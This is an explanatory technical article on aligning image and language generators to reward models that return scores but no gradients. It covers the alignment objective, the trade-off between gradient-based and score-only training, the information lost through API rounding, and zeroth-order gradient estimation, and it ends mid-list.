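# Reward models behind APIs: aligning generative models to scorers that return scores but no gradients

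## What is an API-only reward model, and what is it used for?

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that scores the outputs of a generative model (the generator), such as an image or language model. The score is a number meant to track how good or how safe people would judge an output to be. Developers use these scores to align the generator. They can train it to produce high-scoring outputs more often, or leave it unchanged and keep only the best-scoring of several outputs.

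An API-only reward model (API-only scorer for short) runs on its provider's servers behind an application programming interface, or API. In each query, a customer sends one output and gets one score back. Each query takes time and often costs money. The customer cannot read the model's weights, compute how a small change to the output would change the score, or keep a copy of the current version. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-4o, when prompted to grade pictures, and Perspective API, a Google service that rates comments for toxicity and that Google has decided to close.

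### From human comparisons to a score

Reward models became prominent through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training technique behind ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps: training a language model that can follow a user's questions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and adjusting the language model so that its answers score higher.

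The preferences usually come as comparisons. A person sees a prompt $x$ with two outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and picks the better one. Turning a pile of such choices into a scoring function takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. A popular one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, adopt and which amounts to

$$\Pr(\text{a person prefers } y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

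Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward of output $y$ for prompt $x$, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two outputs. The probability depends only on the gap between them. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

A developer fits the model by adjusting the parameters of $r$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible. This means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the output the person chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. For text, the network often starts as a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number.

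Only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter, so adding 10 to all of them changes no predicted choice, and the zero point of such a scorer is arbitrary. A customer learns very little from a score of 7.2 until they can compare it with another output's score for the same prompt, such as 6.1.

### The alignment objective

Given a reward, the obvious thing to do is to make the generator's average reward as high as possible. Developers usually hold back from that, because the reward is only a proxy for what people want, and a generator can push the score up without getting any better (overoptimization). So they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Write $\pi$ for the aligned generator's distribution over outputs and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the original's. The objective is

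$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over outputs of the aligned generator. It measures roughly how much more probable the new generator makes its own outputs than the old one did. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the generator near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

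This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal generator $\pi^*$ gives each output its original probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, divided by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, derives this in one line by rewriting the objective, up to sign and scale, as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the generator $\pi$, the optimum is where the divergence reaches its minimum of zero, which happens only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

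Suppose a generator has just three possible outputs for some prompt:

| Output | Reward | Original probability | Aligned, β = 5 | Aligned, β = 1 | Aligned, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 54% | 28% | 7% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 33% | 38% | 27% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 13% | 34% | 66% |

At β = 1 the three weights are 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 7.39, which sum to about 2.15. Dividing each weight by that sum gives the column. The average reward rises from 0.50 to 1.06, and subtracting the penalty of 0.30 leaves an objective of 0.77 after rounding. A generator that always produced C would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.30, so its objective would be −0.30, which is worse than with no alignment.

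The solution requires only scores from $r$, not its gradient. But it also requires $Z(x)$, a sum over every output the generator could produce, which nobody can compute for images or long texts. Practical methods therefore have to approximate the target without computing $Z(x)$, and the ways to do this depend on how the generator makes its outputs.

### How the generators work

A diffusion model learns from pictures that its developers have corrupted with noise, and the learning consists of undoing the corruption. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, describe the process for newcomers. To make a new picture:

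1. The program draws the source noise, an array of random numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution.
2. A neural network takes the array, the text prompt and the step number, and estimates how much of the array is noise.
3. The sampler removes part of that noise, which leaves a slightly cleaner array.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no noise remains.
5. In models such as Stable Diffusion the array is a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder expands it into pixels.

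The number of repeats varies a lot. *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (Schweiger, Cremers and Ram, 2026) uses 50 steps with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 8 with SDXL-Lightning, a faster model whose source noise has 65,536 numbers.

Some samplers add fresh random noise at every step and some add none. The popular sampler DDIM controls this with a setting $\eta$, and at $\eta = 0$ the starting array alone determines the picture. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) covers both kinds by treating all the random numbers used, from the starting array through the last step, as a single vector $z$. Sampling is then a function $M_\theta(z)$ from noise to picture, and the picture's score is $r(M_\theta(z))$. The closely related flow models learn a velocity that carries noise to data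 instead of a denoiser, but they are also functions from noise to picture. These functions are continuous, so someone who knew how to change the pixels to raise the score could work backwards to a corresponding change in the noise or in the generator's weights.

A language model's output can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, because it consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) chosen from a finite list. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the discreteness of text already makes the alignment objective non-differentiable, which is why developers typically use reinforcement learning for language models. Their standard method uses the reward model's score, never its gradient, even when the reward model is open and runs on the same machine.

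### Levels of access

How much a scorer gives away comes in degrees, and each degree includes the ones below it.

At the bottom is a ranking: the scorer indicates which of two outputs is better and nothing more. Yeh, Lee and Chen (2024), in *Training-free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons*, worked this way with GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Flash 1.5. They found the models more accurate at picking one image out of two than eight out of sixteen, so they sorted sixteen candidates by pairwise questions, at most about 32 of them, and gave the top half or so a reward of +1 and the rest −1. A ranking loses the spacing between outputs, and the spacing matters. If C's reward in the table above were 5 instead of 2, the order of the outputs would stay the same, yet at β = 1 C's share would go from 34% to 91%. (Human comparisons get around this only because people disagree. A 73–27 split reveals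 a gap of 1 under Bradley–Terry, while a judge that always prefers C to B reveals only the sign.)

*Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (Balduzzi and Ghifary, 2015) defines a zeroth-order black box as a function that users can query for its value at any point but not for its gradient. An API-only scorer that returns numbers fits this definition.

A richer form of access returns the score with its gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each part of the input would affect the score. Optimisation theorists use the term "first-order oracle" for a source that returns both. Confusingly, as Balduzzi and Ghifary note, the 1983 work that introduced the black-box model of optimisation assumed that the box returned gradients too. A provider could in principle return gradients and still keep its model's weights private.

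Having the full weights is the highest level of access. Anyone who has them can differentiate the scorer, study its internals, and keep running the same version for as long as they like. Keeping the same version is the only protection against the scorer changing partway through a training run.

### Three situations under one label

In this literature, "black-box" and "non-differentiable" refer to at least three different situations, and readers can easily apply a result from one to another where it doesn't hold.

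One kind is the sealed scorer, a neural network that has gradients but runs on someone else's server, so outsiders can't access them. Small changes to a picture produce small changes in its score, so in principle outsiders can query it to find changes that raise the score, or train an open model to imitate it and use that model's gradients.

Another kind of reward has no useful gradient even for its owner. Tang and colleagues use the size of an image file after JPEG compression. *Mage-Flow* (2026), which describes an image model trained partly with reinforcement learning, rewards legible lettering. A text-reading model transcribes the picture, and the score for each required phrase is one minus the number of wrong characters divided by the phrase's length. A sign that should read OPEN but comes out as OPFN gets 0.75. Faint changes to the pixels leave the transcription and the score unchanged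 until a letter flips and the score jumps. Object counts and a person's yes-or-no clicks behave the same way. Yeh and colleagues also tried human feedback of this kind, with one of the authors choosing among sixteen candidate pictures at each step.

In the remaining case, researchers have an open scorer but treat its gradient as unavailable in an experiment. Tang and colleagues say they withheld an open aesthetic scorer's gradient from their method to simulate an API that returns only scores. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) makes the same assumption about an aesthetic scorer and allows 15,360 queries over four rounds.

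The labels in the papers don't match these differences. Yeh and colleagues call both commercial APIs and human judgement "non-differentiable". *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (2026) lists the aesthetic score as differentiable and calls only GenEval, a test of whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for, non-differentiable. Tang and colleagues, however, use the aesthetic score as their non-differentiable reward. Both usages are defensible, since the term can describe either the function itself or the access people have to it. A scorer can also be both closed and discontinuous. For example, a commercial judge that returns only whole marks out of ten gives no access to its gradient, and the rounding removes most of the information the score could have carried.

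### The scorers themselves

Aesthetic scorers rate how attractive a picture is. The best-known open one is the LAION aesthetics predictor. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as a linear model on top of the outputs of CLIP, a network that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers. It was trained on 176,000 human ratings between 1 and 10. The highest-rated images were mostly artwork, so a large gain on this score may partly reflect a shift toward images that look like artwork. Related open scorers also take the prompt into account. *CARINOX* (2025) describes HPS and PickScore as versions of CLIP adapted to human preference data, and ImageReward as a standalone model that learned from human evaluations of relevance and quality. A commercial aesthetic scorer provides the same kind of rating through an API.

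Safety classifiers estimate the probability that an output is toxic, violent, sexual or otherwise against some policy. Alignment should lower this probability, so the reward is its negative, or a penalty that applies above a threshold. A developer may have little choice of classifier, because if a platform will filter the outputs with its own, the generator has to satisfy that one, whether or not the platform publishes it.

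Language-model judges are general models that grade outputs according to written instructions. They are attractive because developers can change the reward just by rewording the instructions. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* used LLaVA, a model that can describe images, to check whether a picture matched its prompt, and noted that in principle any question could define a reward. By 2026, such judges had become part of building a new image model. *Mage-Flow* uses the language model Qwen3.5-27B to grade pictures against a bank of detailed quality criteria. It sends each training prompt to exactly one evaluator, so scores for beauty never mix with scores for spelling.

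Many published "black-box" experiments on images use only openly available scorers. Schweiger and colleagues use "black-box" in their title and test on ImageReward and HPSv2, a later version of HPS. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) frames image generation as black-box optimisation, and its objectives include plain CLIP similarity and an aesthetic metric. Yeh and colleagues base their main results on the LAION predictor, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2.

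Researchers have good reasons to use open scorers as stand-ins. Open scorers are free, other groups can repeat the experiment, and researchers can compare a gradient-free method with the true gradient, as Tang and colleagues did when they found that the true gradient needed far fewer steps. But open scorers don't reproduce the fees, rate limits and unannounced changes that can come with a commercial API. Schweiger and colleagues used 400 reward calls on each of 200 prompts, or 80,000 calls for one generator and one reward. That takes only computing time on a local copy of ImageReward, but a commercial judge would require 80,000 paid requests and might not give the same picture the same score twice. Results on stand-ins probably overstate how well the methods would work with API-only reward models, though it is hard to say by how much without testing them on those models.

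Yeh and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o and Gemini used real commercial APIs, but it was small. It had four scenarios, in which a teacher, an artist, a researcher and a journalist each wanted a certain kind of illustration, with one prompt per scenario. To check whether the steering had worked, they used PickScore to divide 100% among the unsteered picture and the two steered ones. For the researcher, the unsteered picture got 9.3%, the Gemini one 21.3% and the GPT-4o one 69.4%. For the journalist, the three were almost level, at 32.7%, 34.2% and 33.1% respectively. Even this experiment therefore relied on an open scorer for evaluation, and the percentages measure PickScore's agreement with the commercial judges' choices.

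## Why can a scorer behind an API not be differentiated?

To train a generator towards a higher score, a developer needs to know how the score responds to a small change in the generator's parameters. Write $\theta$ for those parameters and $y = M_\theta(z)$ for the picture that the generator makes from source noise $z$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(y) = \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\top} \nabla_y\, r(y)$$

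The matrix $\partial y/\partial\theta$ describes how each number in the picture changes when each parameter changes. It depends only on the generator, so anyone with the generator's weights can work with it. The vector $\nabla_y r$ describes how the score changes when each number in the picture changes. It depends on the scorer's weights, and the API does not return it. For a colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels, this vector has 786,432 entries, while a query returns a single number.

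A toy generator has one parameter and two pixels. Raising the parameter by one unit raises the left pixel by 2 and lowers the right pixel by 1. If the score gains 0.3 per unit of the left pixel and loses 0.1 per unit of the right, the slope of the score with respect to the parameter is 2 × 0.3 + (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.7, and the developer should raise the parameter. A developer who calls the scorer through an API knows the 2 and the −1 but not the 0.3 and the −0.1. If the score instead gained 0.1 per unit of the left pixel and 0.3 per unit of the right, the slope would be −0.1 and the developer should lower the parameter.

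Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, starts at the score and works backwards one layer at a time, so it needs the missing vector first. It never builds the full matrix $\partial y/\partial\theta$, which would have some 600 trillion entries for a generator with 800 million parameters. When a score arrives over the internet, the customer's software has no record of how it was computed, so it treats the score as a constant, whose gradient is zero.

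### What developers do when they have the gradient

In 2023 two groups published nearly the same method for scorers with open weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, call theirs DRaFT. One round of training runs as follows:

1. The program draws a prompt and some source noise, and the sampler makes a picture in 50 denoising steps.
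2. The scorer rates the finished picture.
3. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the score through the scorer to the picture, and from there through the decoder and the last $K$ denoising steps.
4. The optimiser moves the generator's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the score.

Memory is the first obstacle, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every step it passes through. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), who introduced AlignProp in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, estimate that backpropagating through the whole chain of Stable Diffusion would take about a terabyte of GPU memory. They halved this to 512 GB by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices (LoRA), with 800,000 parameters instead of 800 million. They then stored only some of the intermediate results and recomputed the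 rest during the backward pass, which reduced the memory needed to 15 GB but roughly doubled the computation per step.

The other obstacle is that each denoising step multiplies the gradient by another matrix. If every step enlarged the gradient by 10%, fifty steps would enlarge it 117-fold. Clark and colleagues found that gradients grew sharply as they backpropagated through more steps, and that training on the aesthetic score got worse beyond 10 steps. When Prabhudesai and colleagues backpropagated through the full chain, their generator was making the same picture for every prompt within two passes through the training data.

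Two groups disagree about how many of the final denoising steps, $K$, to differentiate. Clark and colleagues found $K = 1$ the most compute-efficient. They then roughly doubled efficiency, for about 10% more computation, by adding fresh noise to the finished picture, denoising it again and combining the gradients. Prabhudesai and colleagues drew $K$ at random between 0 and 50 each time and reached an average reward of 3.30 on the preference scorer HPSv2, against 2.91 with $K = 1$. The groups used different training schedules, so neither result refutes the other, but both are evidence against differentiating the whole chain every time.

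Without the scorer's gradient, an API customer also can't use several methods besides fine-tuning as they stand. Clark and colleagues describe two: DOODL, which uses the scorer's gradient to adjust the source noise of one picture without changing the generator, and guidance, which uses a gradient to steer each denoising step. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) adds Adjoint Matching, a method from control theory that also needs the reward's gradient.

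### How much the gradient was worth, and is worth now

The early comparisons were lopsided. The rival was DDPO, the reinforcement-learning method from *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, which uses scores alone. Clark and colleagues trained on 45 prompts, each naming a common animal, and report that DRaFT raised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster. DDPO needed 50,000 reward queries to reach 7.4. (That figure came from DDPO's authors, who reran the experiment because their published results had used faulty code.)

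Prabhudesai and colleagues found a smaller but still large gap. On four GPUs, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. People shown pairs of pictures preferred AlignProp's image quality to DDPO's 82.4% of the time and its match to the prompt 63.6% of the time. These human votes matter because raising the score faster doesn't by itself mean the pictures are better. Clark and colleagues' models, for example, ended up producing near-identical high-scoring pictures.

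These ratios are for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and one early reinforcement-learning method, and score-only training has improved a great deal since then. Most of the improvement came from variants of GRPO, an algorithm that makes several pictures for one prompt and compares their scores. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reported results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a prompt-matching test. Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 after 5,600 steps, and TempFlow-GRPO reached 0.97 after 3,800. A method called AWM matched Flow-GRPO, with a reported training speedup of 8 to 24 times in wall-clock time.

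Gradient methods have improved too. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *LeapAlign* that the early denoising steps largely fix a picture's layout, but methods with $K = 1$ never update those steps directly. Their method first generates a picture as usual, then picks two random moments in the process and replaces the long path from noise to picture with two large leaps, so the gradient passes through only two evaluations of the network. It also shrinks the part of the gradient that multiplies across both leaps to 0.3 of its size, which worked better in their tests than removing it or keeping it whole.

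Their experiments include the fairest recent comparison between the two approaches. They trained the open image model FLUX.1-dev with the same reward (HPSv2.1), the same prompts and the same number of iterations for every method, then tested on GenEval:

| Method | Uses the scorer's gradient? | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained FLUX.1-dev | – | 0.6535 |
| DRTune, the best older gradient method | Yes | 0.7101 |
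| MixGRPO | No | 0.7232 |
| LeapAlign | Yes | 0.7420 |

LeapAlign's lead over MixGRPO is less than two points, and MixGRPO beat every older gradient method in the test. LeapAlign's developers ran the comparison with equal numbers of iterations, which may not take equal computing time. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training without the gradient is still 200 times less efficient in general. The survey's higher GenEval figures don't show that score-only training has overtaken gradient methods, because they are for a different generator and a score-only method can train directly on GenEval's scores, which have no gradient for LeapAlign to use.

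Where a gradient exists, it is probably still the better tool for images. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, replay the sampler's recorded steps and recompute only a few of them with gradients, so memory use depends on the number recomputed rather than the length of the chain. On FLUX.1-dev they raised HPSv2.1 from 0.302 to as much as 0.413 in 300 iterations of 64 pictures, or 19,200 scored pictures, though they compared their methods only with other gradient methods. *FewStepRL* (2026), which tests both gradient and score-only methods on generators that need only a few steps, recommends the reward gradient wherever a developer has the computing resources for it. Video can require too much computation, and some rewards, such as the accuracy of lettering, cannot supply a gradient. How much is lost without the gradient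 depends heavily on the method that replaces it. In the same tests, one family of score-only methods reached high rewards in relatively few iterations, while a GRPO-style method made hardly any progress on images.

### What an API returns instead

Commercial safety services differ in how fine-grained their scores are. Perspective returns a probability, and OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates an image's severity as 0, 2, 4 or 6 in each category. Google's SafeSearch returns one of five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". To use the phrases as a reward, a customer has to assign numbers to them, and numbering them 1 to 5 assumes that the gaps between them are equal, which Google does not guarantee.

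Developers often instruct language-model judges to return coarse scores. *Lens* (2026) describes a text-to-image model whose developers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as the reward function. For each criterion, the judge had to return 1 if the picture fully satisfied it and 0 if the picture clearly failed. A picture that partly satisfies a criterion fits neither instruction, and a generator that improves from clear failure to near success may earn no more reward. The judge in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) gives whole numbers from 0 to 10, where 7 and 8 both stand for clear success with minor defects. Fixing one of several minor defects may not change the score.

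A gradient describes how the score responds to very small changes in the input, and rounding usually hides those responses. Suppose an aesthetic scorer computes 6.432 for a picture and reports 6.4. If the customer alters the picture slightly and the true score rises by 0.003 to 6.435, the API still reports 6.4. The reported score would change only if the true score had started within 0.003 below a rounding boundary. From 6.448, for example, it would jump from 6.4 to 6.5. If the true score is equally likely to lie anywhere between two boundaries, the chance of a change is 0.003 / 0.1, or 3%.

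| Scorer rounds to | Chance that a rise of 0.003 shows | Reported rise when it shows | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30% | 0.01 | 3 times |
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.1 | 33 times |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1 | 333 times |

The customer therefore sees either no slope or one that is far too steep. Asking again about the same two pictures doesn't help unless the scores also contain random noise. Making a bigger change would get past the rounding, but the customer would then be comparing two distinct pictures and would learn little about the slope at either.

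Rounding affects methods that compare whole pictures much less. If one picture scores 5.83 and another 6.91, reporting 5.8 and 6.9 loses almost nothing, and the rounding errors largely cancel over many varied pictures. Some language model APIs also return the probabilities of possible replies, which lets users recover some of the detail lost to rounding. For example, if a model used as a judge gives 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8, the user can calculate a weighted average of 7.4.

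Even an unrounded probability flattens out near 0 and 1. Classifiers usually compute an unbounded number $u$ and convert it to a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, whose slope is $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$, lowering $u$ by 0.1 lowers the probability by about 0.025. At $p = 0.001$, the same improvement lowers it by only 0.0001, which is lost if the service reports three decimals. A service that replies only "flagged" or "not flagged" hides even more, because its reply doesn't change unless an improvement crosses the threshold.

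Some information is lost before the picture reaches the network. A deployed scorer is a chain, $r(y) = q(s(p(y)))$, where $p$ now stands for the preprocessing, $s$ for the neural network and $q$ for the step that turns the network's output into a reply. Common versions of CLIP, the network that many aesthetic scorers are built on, take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. Shrinking a 1024 × 1024 picture to that size merges about 21 original pixels into each new one, so changes that cancel out within a block of merged pixels may never reach the network.

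Someone who knows what preprocessing a scorer uses may be able to write a differentiable version of it. Clark and colleagues, for example, wanted to reward pictures that compress well, and the usual JPEG software has no gradient, so they wrote a version that does. When the preprocessing is hidden and an alteration has no effect on the score, the customer can't tell whether the network is insensitive to it or the provider's software removed it first.

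A provider can also limit how many queries a customer sends. At one query per second, the 50,000 queries that DDPO used would take about 14 hours. The provider must approve any higher limit. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, set February 2026 as the last month to request an increase.

### Why language models lose less

For a language model, differentiation fails at the sampling step, before the text reaches the scorer. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 40% and "a" a probability of 30%. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "the" if the number is below 0.4, "a" if it is between 0.4 and 0.7, and some other token if it is higher. A draw of 0.55 picks "a". If training raises the probability of "the" to 40.1% and takes the difference from the other tokens, leaving "a" at 30%, the same draw still picks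 "a", so the text and its score don't change. The derivative of this one score with respect to the parameters is therefore zero, except at the points where the choice flips, where it doesn't exist.

An open reward model could still supply a gradient with respect to its own input, but that gradient can't be carried back through the choice of token, which doesn't change smoothly. The average score over all possible draws does change smoothly, and policy-gradient methods estimate its slope from the values of the scores and the gradient of the generator's own probabilities. Liang and colleagues treat this as the essential difference between language and image generation. In their account, image researchers borrowed GRPO from language models, where it was needed, and brought its randomness into a setting where a direct gradient was available.

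Whether gradients can pass through a generator depends on whether generation is continuous or discrete, and text generation can be either. Lamba and colleagues describe Diffusion-LM, which turns Gaussian noise into word vectors by repeated denoising and so allows gradient-based control much as an image generator does. LLaDA, a larger diffusion language model, masks and predicts whole tokens, which breaks the gradient path again.

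When the reward model sits behind an API, developers of ordinary language models still lose access to its internal features, among other things. Just before the final layer produces a score, a reward model represents the answer as a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A developer who has the weights can check whether a new answer's list resembles those of the answers in the training data, and distrust the score if it doesn't.

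An API also makes it harder to estimate how uncertain a score is. A developer with the training data can train several copies of a reward model from different starting points and see where their scores differ. If three copies give one answer 7.1, 7.0 and 7.2, and another answer 9.8, 4.1 and 6.9, the averages are close, at 7.1 and 6.9, but the wide spread on the second answer suggests that its scores are unreliable. A customer whose API serves the copy that gave 9.8 will train towards the second answer. The customer can combine scorers from several providers, but their scores may differ because their makers wanted different things, which makes the spread harder to interpret.

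Training also changes what the generator writes, so the reward model gradually has to score answers less like those it was trained on. Its owner can collect human comparisons of the new answers and retrain it. An API customer who finds scoring errors on these answers can't retrain the model and can only work around them, for instance by adding a penalty to the score or, if the scorer is a language-model judge, by rewriting its instructions.

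## How well can a gradient be estimated from scores alone?

A customer who cannot get the scorer's gradient can still estimate a slope by changing the input slightly, requesting a new score, and dividing the change in the score by the size of the change in the input. For an image generator, a natural input to change is the source noise $z$, which consists of $d$ numbers. The score as a function of this noise is $f(z) = r(M_\theta(z))$. An estimate of the gradient of $f$ that uses only values of $f$ is called a zeroth-order estimate.

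### From two scores to a slope

Take a random direction $v$, a list of $d$ independent numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution. If the step size $\mu$ is small, moving from $z$ to $z + \mu v$ changes the score by about $\mu\,\nabla f(z)\cdot v$. Dividing by $\mu$ gives the slope along $v$, and multiplying this slope by $v$ turns it into a vector. The result is the one-sided estimator:

$$\hat g = \frac{f(z+\mu v) - f(z)}{\mu}\, v$$

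A single estimate points either along $v$ or exactly against it, so it is usually nowhere near the direction of the gradient. But the average over all random directions is right, because the matrix $vv^\top$ averages to the identity:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\nabla f\cdot v)\,v] = \mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\,\nabla f = \nabla f$$

*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) bases its algorithms on this identity. In practice, the customer draws $K$ directions and averages the $K$ estimates. This takes $K+1$ queries, since all the estimates use the same $f(z)$.

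The symmetric estimator steps both ways along each direction and takes $2K$ queries:

$$\hat g = \frac{f(z+\mu v) - f(z-\mu v)}{2\mu}\, v$$

The symmetric estimator cancels the effect of curvature. If the score is $x^2$, the true slope at $x = 1$ is 2. With a step of 0.1, the one-sided estimate is (1.21 − 1)/0.1 = 2.1, and the symmetric one is (1.21 − 0.81)/0.2 = 2.0. Over many Gaussian directions, the curvature error also averages out of the one-sided estimator, because it has opposite signs for $v$ and $-v$. The one-sided estimator is therefore better when scores are exact and steps are small, since it covers almost twice as many directions with the same number of queries. When scores are noisy, the symmetric estimator is better because its two points are twice as far apart, which halves the variance due to noise for the same number of queries.

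### Choosing the step size

Two errors pull the choice of $\mu$ in opposite directions. Suppose the score along some direction varies as $\sin t$, so that its true slope at $t = 0$ is 1, and each returned score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The symmetric estimator then gives:

| Step size | Average estimated slope | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 3.54 |
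| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With a step of 0.01, the noise is several times as large as the slope. With a step of 3, the estimate is very stable but wrong, because the two points lie on opposite sides of a wave. In general, both estimators average to the gradient of a blurred function, $f_\mu(z) = \mathbb{E}[f(z+\mu v)]$, and a larger $\mu$ blurs away more detail.

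If the errors have standard deviation $s$ and the score's third derivative along the direction is $f'''$, the best step is about $(3s/|f'''|)^{1/3}$, or 0.53 in this example. A customer can measure $s$ by sending the same picture several times, but must find a good step by trial and error because $f'''$ is unknown. Averaging repeated calls reduces the noise slowly. Halving the error in the slope takes eight times as many queries, even if the customer readjusts the step each time. (Rounded scores, discussed in the previous section, also rule out very small steps.)

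Duchi and colleagues assume that both scores in a pair share the same random error, as they would if a simulation ran twice from the same random seed. The error then largely cancels in the difference, and the step can be as small as the customer likes. This assumption fails for a commercial language-model judge that gives the same picture a different mark on each call, because the two errors are separate and do not cancel. A customer using such a judge is closer to the older setting, where each random draw gives a single noisy value. Duchi and colleagues cite a guarantee for that setting, but its error after $k$ rounds shrinks only as $d^{16}/\sqrt{k}$, which makes it useless for images.

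### What dimension costs

For convex functions, the expected distance from the best value after $k$ steps with the true gradient is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. When each step instead uses a pair of scores along one random direction, Duchi and colleagues prove a bound proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$, so reaching the same accuracy takes about $d$ times as many steps. They also prove that no algorithm limited to such pairs can do better in the worst case, except by a constant or logarithmic factor. Image scores are not convex functions of the source noise, so these bounds suggest how hard the problem is but may not hold for a particular scorer.

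Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from an array of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 random numbers. The most direct way to estimate a gradient is to change each number in turn and measure how the score changes, which takes 16,385 queries including the baseline. At one query per second, one gradient would take about four and a half hours, and fifty gradient steps for a single picture would take about nine and a half days.

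Random directions are cheaper, but the estimate is much worse. For $K$ Gaussian directions and exact scores, the average squared length of the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2 = \|\nabla f\|^2\left(1 + \frac{d+1}{K}\right)$$

With $K = 16$ the bracket is about 1,025, so the estimate is typically 32 times as long as the gradient, but its component along the gradient is only about as long as the gradient itself. The cosine of the angle between the two is about $\sqrt{16/16{,}384}$, or 0.03, which corresponds to 88 degrees. A small step along the estimate therefore raises the score about 1/32 as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. Reaching a cosine of 0.1 takes about 165 directions, and reaching 0.5 takes about 5,500.

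Noise in the scores increases the number of directions needed. Reaching the same cosine takes twice as many directions if the noise in a score difference is typically as large as the real difference, and ten times as many if the noise is three times as large.

An estimate that is almost perpendicular to the gradient can still be useful over many steps, because the movements along the gradient add up while the random movements partly cancel. If the gradient stayed the same, the total movement along it would equal the random movement after 1,024 steps of 16 directions each. That takes 16,384 directions, about as many as measuring every coordinate once, so the random method doesn't reduce the total. But it can make its first update after 17 queries instead of 16,385.

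The number of inputs, $d$, can also overstate the difficulty. Suppose the score bends downward with curvature $\lambda$ in only $m$ directions, which include the gradient's, and doesn't bend in the others. The best step along the true gradient gains $\|\nabla f\|^2/2\lambda$. With one random direction per step and exact scores, the best average gain is $\|\nabla f\|^2/\big(2(m+2)\lambda\big)$. The slowdown is a factor of $m + 2$, however large $d$ is, because moving in the other directions doesn't change the score. If $m$ were 50, estimation would take about 52 times as many steps as using the true gradient, whether there were 16,384 inputs or a billion. Nobody can directly determine $m$ for a commercial scorer, but this kind of structure is a likely reason why the methods below work as well as they do.

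### Using the generator's own gradient

A developer with an open generator doesn't have to estimate everything. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning-Free Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, an earlier version of their paper on noise optimisation, compare three estimators for rewards without gradients:

- ZO-SGD perturbs the source noise and treats generator and scorer as one black box, as above.
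- Hybrid-1 adds random noise to the finished picture to estimate the scorer's gradient with respect to pixels. It then carries that estimate back to the source noise with the generator's exact derivatives.
- Hybrid-2 perturbs the source noise, generates new pictures, and estimates the pixel gradient from the differences between those pictures and the original. It also carries the estimate back exactly.

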